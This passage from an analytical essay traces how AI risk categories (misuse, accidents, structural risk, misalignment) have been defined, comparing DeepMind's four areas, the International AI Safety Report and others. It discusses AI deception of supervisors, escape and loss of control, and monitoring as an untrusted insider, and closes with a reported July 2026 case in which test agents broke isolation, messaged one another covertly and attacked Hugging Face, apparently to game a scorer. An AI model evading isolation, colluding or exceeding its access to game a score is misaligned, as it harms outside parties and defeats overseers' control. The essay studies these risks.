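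The article combines misuse and accidents into one category and adds a new one. Its examples of misuse or accidents are cyberattacks, disinformation and system failures, including the 2010 "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange, which Belfield had used only a few months earlier to explain structure. Its structural examples, political polarisation and uncertainty about nuclear deterrence, are much closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant.

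The HSToday article separates misaligned objectives from system crashes, with which they are usually grouped, because the two need different precautions. Telling them apart may also help in dividing money between research on robustness, interpretability and alignment. For example, an AI system that has to keep several cities supplied with electricity might do so by taking power from somewhere else, and an engineer would find no malfunction because the system is working very well.

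In the article, the danger is also that AI "will follow the programming exactly" and find a solution that nobody had anticipated. This corrects the common description of a misaligned system as one that disobeys its makers. On this account, the system acts against its developers' intentions while doing what they literally told it to do, so rebellion is not what makes misalignment a separate risk.

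Before writing about three groups of structural risk, Kyle Kilian worked with Ventura and Bailey on a survey of specialists in government and the private sector, which asked about the likelihood and impact of different AI developments. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) reported increased concern about alignment failures and about AI systems seeking influence, more uncertainty about scenarios with one powerful agent, and confidence in scenarios with many. The survey is evidence that specialists took alignment failures seriously, but it does not show that they classed them as something other than accidents.

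The original three headings also remained in use. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a December 2022 paper on the European Union's proposed AI law, named accident, misuse and structural risks, and cited the Lawfare article for structural risks. So writers had not generally given misalignment its own heading by the end of 2022.

#### Why more capable systems might be worse

Since then, the case for separating misalignment has become stronger. A system usually makes fewer errors as it improves, but one with the wrong goal may become better at pursuing it. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, described misalignment and sabotage by an enemy as risks beyond mere unreliability. It distinguished misalignment from sabotage because misalignment can emerge in training without any adversary and may get worse as systems become more capable. Someone who put all three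 under one heading might expect the next, more capable model to solve misalignment, when it may make it worse.

Better alignment can also increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argued that an AI system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They thought many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They did not regard this as inevitable, and recommended combining alignment with other safeguards, especially good governance. An official deciding how to fund safety work needs to know about this conflict, which is easier to see when misalignment and misuse are separate headings.

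Misalignment, as a separate heading, may also be easier to assign to an existing office than expected. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares a misaligned model to an employee who uses authorised access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly", in the words of an official American definition. Governments already have programmes to detect and limit insider risks, though these have yet to adapt to AI. The comparison does not depend on whether AI has intentions, because the definition includes employees who do harm without meaning to.

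### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing harm on a scale that would significantly affect humanity. Dafoe was one of the 30 authors. Rohin Shah, Scott Emmons and Sebastian Farquhar, who had all taken part in the discussion of Krueger's post, were among the others. They described four areas of risk:

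- **Misuse.** A user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment.** An AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes.** An AI system causes harm without knowing that its actions will have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend.
- **Structural risks.** Harm results from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

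The word "accident" is no longer used, and most of what it covered now falls under either misalignment or mistakes, depending on what the AI system knew. For example, an AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, whereas a system that gives its supervisors a convincing answer it knows to be wrong is misaligned.

Shah and colleagues drew the line there because they wanted to group risks by remedy. They expected testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks on an AI system's actions to prevent most serious mistakes, much as similar methods do for human mistakes. They also expected more capable systems to make fewer mistakes. They proposed two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to try to train a model with the right goals, partly by using AI to help people judge work that is too difficult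 to judge alone. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

#### What it means for an AI system to know

Shah and colleagues used "knowingly" to cover much more than a system that understands what it is doing and goes ahead anyway. They said in a footnote that they had chosen the word for simplicity. Under their full definition, a system is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. These are factors inside the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. The system need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a tool to detect it in the model's internal activity.

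Extrinsic reasons, by contrast, lie in the surroundings. Suppose an AI system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral but has not said so. The joke would normally be funny, but here it is a mistake because the system lacked the information it needed.

This definition covers some surprising cases. One of the paper's examples of misalignment is software that rejects loan applications from minority groups more often because part of the model takes their status into account. Most people would call that discrimination, and few would say the software knew it was acting against the bank's wishes. Even the Uber crash might count, because the flaw that kept the software from tracking Elaine Herzberg's path was inside the system. Anyone who reads only the short definition could easily classify both cases as mistakes.

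Shah and colleagues used the broad definition because they wanted supervisors to find out everything that contributed to a model's answer, including habits left by training, and then ask whether they approve. That method could work on both a biased loan program and a scheming superintelligence. It cannot help if the cause is outside the model, for example when an AI system designs a new compound with destructive properties that nobody could have predicted from the model.

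#### Fast and slow loss of control

Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk comes almost directly from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 Lawfare article. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked whether changing one person's behaviour would make much difference, and Shah and colleagues asked the same about changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Later in their paper, they cited the article and added the condition that a structural risk develops slowly enough to give people plenty of time to counteract it.

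A risk can meet one of the two conditions for being structural without meeting the other. Belfield's "flash war" between automated defences meets the first, because no single system is at fault, but not the second, because there is no time to intervene. The second condition is useful mainly for separating structural risks from mistakes, which Shah and colleagues limited to short sequences of actions.

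It also lets them classify loss of control as misalignment when an AI system actively escapes human control, and as a structural risk when AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until people have little say. The first part of Christiano's essay would therefore come under structure and most of the second under misalignment. This is better than treating all misalignment as structural, or none of it, because the two scenarios call for different precautions. Monitoring might catch a model trying to copy itself to another computer, but it would not catch the loss of control in an economy where every model does what its owner asks and nobody controls the result.

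Shah and colleagues warned that their areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape, which would also involve misuse. They also thought mistakes were most likely to cause severe harm in settings such as the military, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the danger. That explanation fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective on accidents.

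Shah and colleagues called structural risk a much bigger category than the others, but gave it about one page out of more than 100 and offered no plan for it. They left it out of the rest of the paper because addressing it often requires new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. That is a fair limit for a technical paper. But they also wrote that examining a model is enough to assess whether it is misaligned on given inputs, whereas the other three areas require looking at how people are using it. Krueger's objection would apply here, because an examination might establish that a model is misaligned but would not explain why a company released it anyway.

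### Where other schemes put loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report*, which independent experts write with the backing of many governments, divides risks differently from Google DeepMind, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its 2026 edition puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to problems of reliability. The malfunctions category is very close to the old accident category. The report's systemic risks, such as changes to the labour market, overlap with structural risk but do not include all the pressures on developers that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

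Calling loss of control a malfunction makes it sound more like a defect than a conflict, but researchers still have to study defects and conflicts separately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes a system's capabilities for undermining control from its propensity to use them against its developers' preferences. A reliability test would measure neither very well. The same document quotes an earlier edition of the international report, according to which some experts considered loss of control implausible over the following several years and others considered it likely.

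*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), another survey of the field, has main headings for misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It moves accidents out of the main list and into a later group with race dynamics, indifference and collective action problems. It thus treats accidents as a condition that can contribute to many sorts of harm, which is how Clarke and Whittlestone had wanted people to think about structure.

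| Source | Where misalignment or loss of control goes | Other main headings |
|---|---|---|
| Vold and Harris, 2021 | Accidental risks | Structural risks, misuse |
| HSToday, 2022 | Its own heading | Misuse or accidents, structural risks |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Its own heading, with gradual loss of control under structural risks | Misuse, mistakes |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 | Its own heading | Misuse, systemic risks |
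| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Malfunctions | Malicious use, systemic risks |

Misuse changed least across these five schemes. The accident category changed most, probably because it had always contained two problems: systems that fail at their task and systems that succeed at the wrong task. The difference mattered little in practice as long as AI systems could do little on their own.

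### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About a week after the attack, OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The classification that follows is an exercise and does not come from either organisation.

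The break-in was an accident in the Lawfare article's sense, because the agents behaved in ways OpenAI did not intend. Calling it an accident leads to some obvious repairs, such as better isolation, but leaves open whether the agents got out of a badly built test by chance or by trying to. These possibilities would worry people to very different degrees.

Misuse fits poorly because, although the agents were attacking a real company, no malicious user had directed them to do it. Running such a test without adequate safeguards was arguably irresponsible, but few readers of the split have taken "misuse" to include a developer's carelessness.

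Misalignment fits better, at least if METR was right about the motive. An agent that attacks an outside company to learn how its work is scored is pursuing the score in a way its developers would not endorse. That would be enough to count as misalignment under the broad definition that Shah and colleagues used. If "knowingly" is taken in its everyday sense, we would also need evidence that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds, and some of the 700 may have done so while others did not. The insider comparison is useful here because a security team would restrict an employee's access whether or not the employee knew the action was out of bounds.

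Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. The Singapore document uses the term only for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", and OpenAI did regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes instead that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one, even with AI far below superintelligence. On that view, OpenAI lost control of its evaluation until it contained the agents, but kept control of the company's systems as a whole. This seems more informative than a simple yes or no.

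The structural heading is the hardest to judge. The 2019 test is whether changing one agent's behaviour would have made a difference, and it probably would not have, because hundreds of agents acted together. But that test assumes separate people with separate motives. If many of the agents were copies of one model, OpenAI could change all of them by retraining it, and the case would no longer look structural. Separately, competition may have affected how quickly OpenAI ran the evaluation or how well it isolated the agents, but showing that would take evidence about decisions inside the company, of the sort that investigators and reporters eventually found for Uber.
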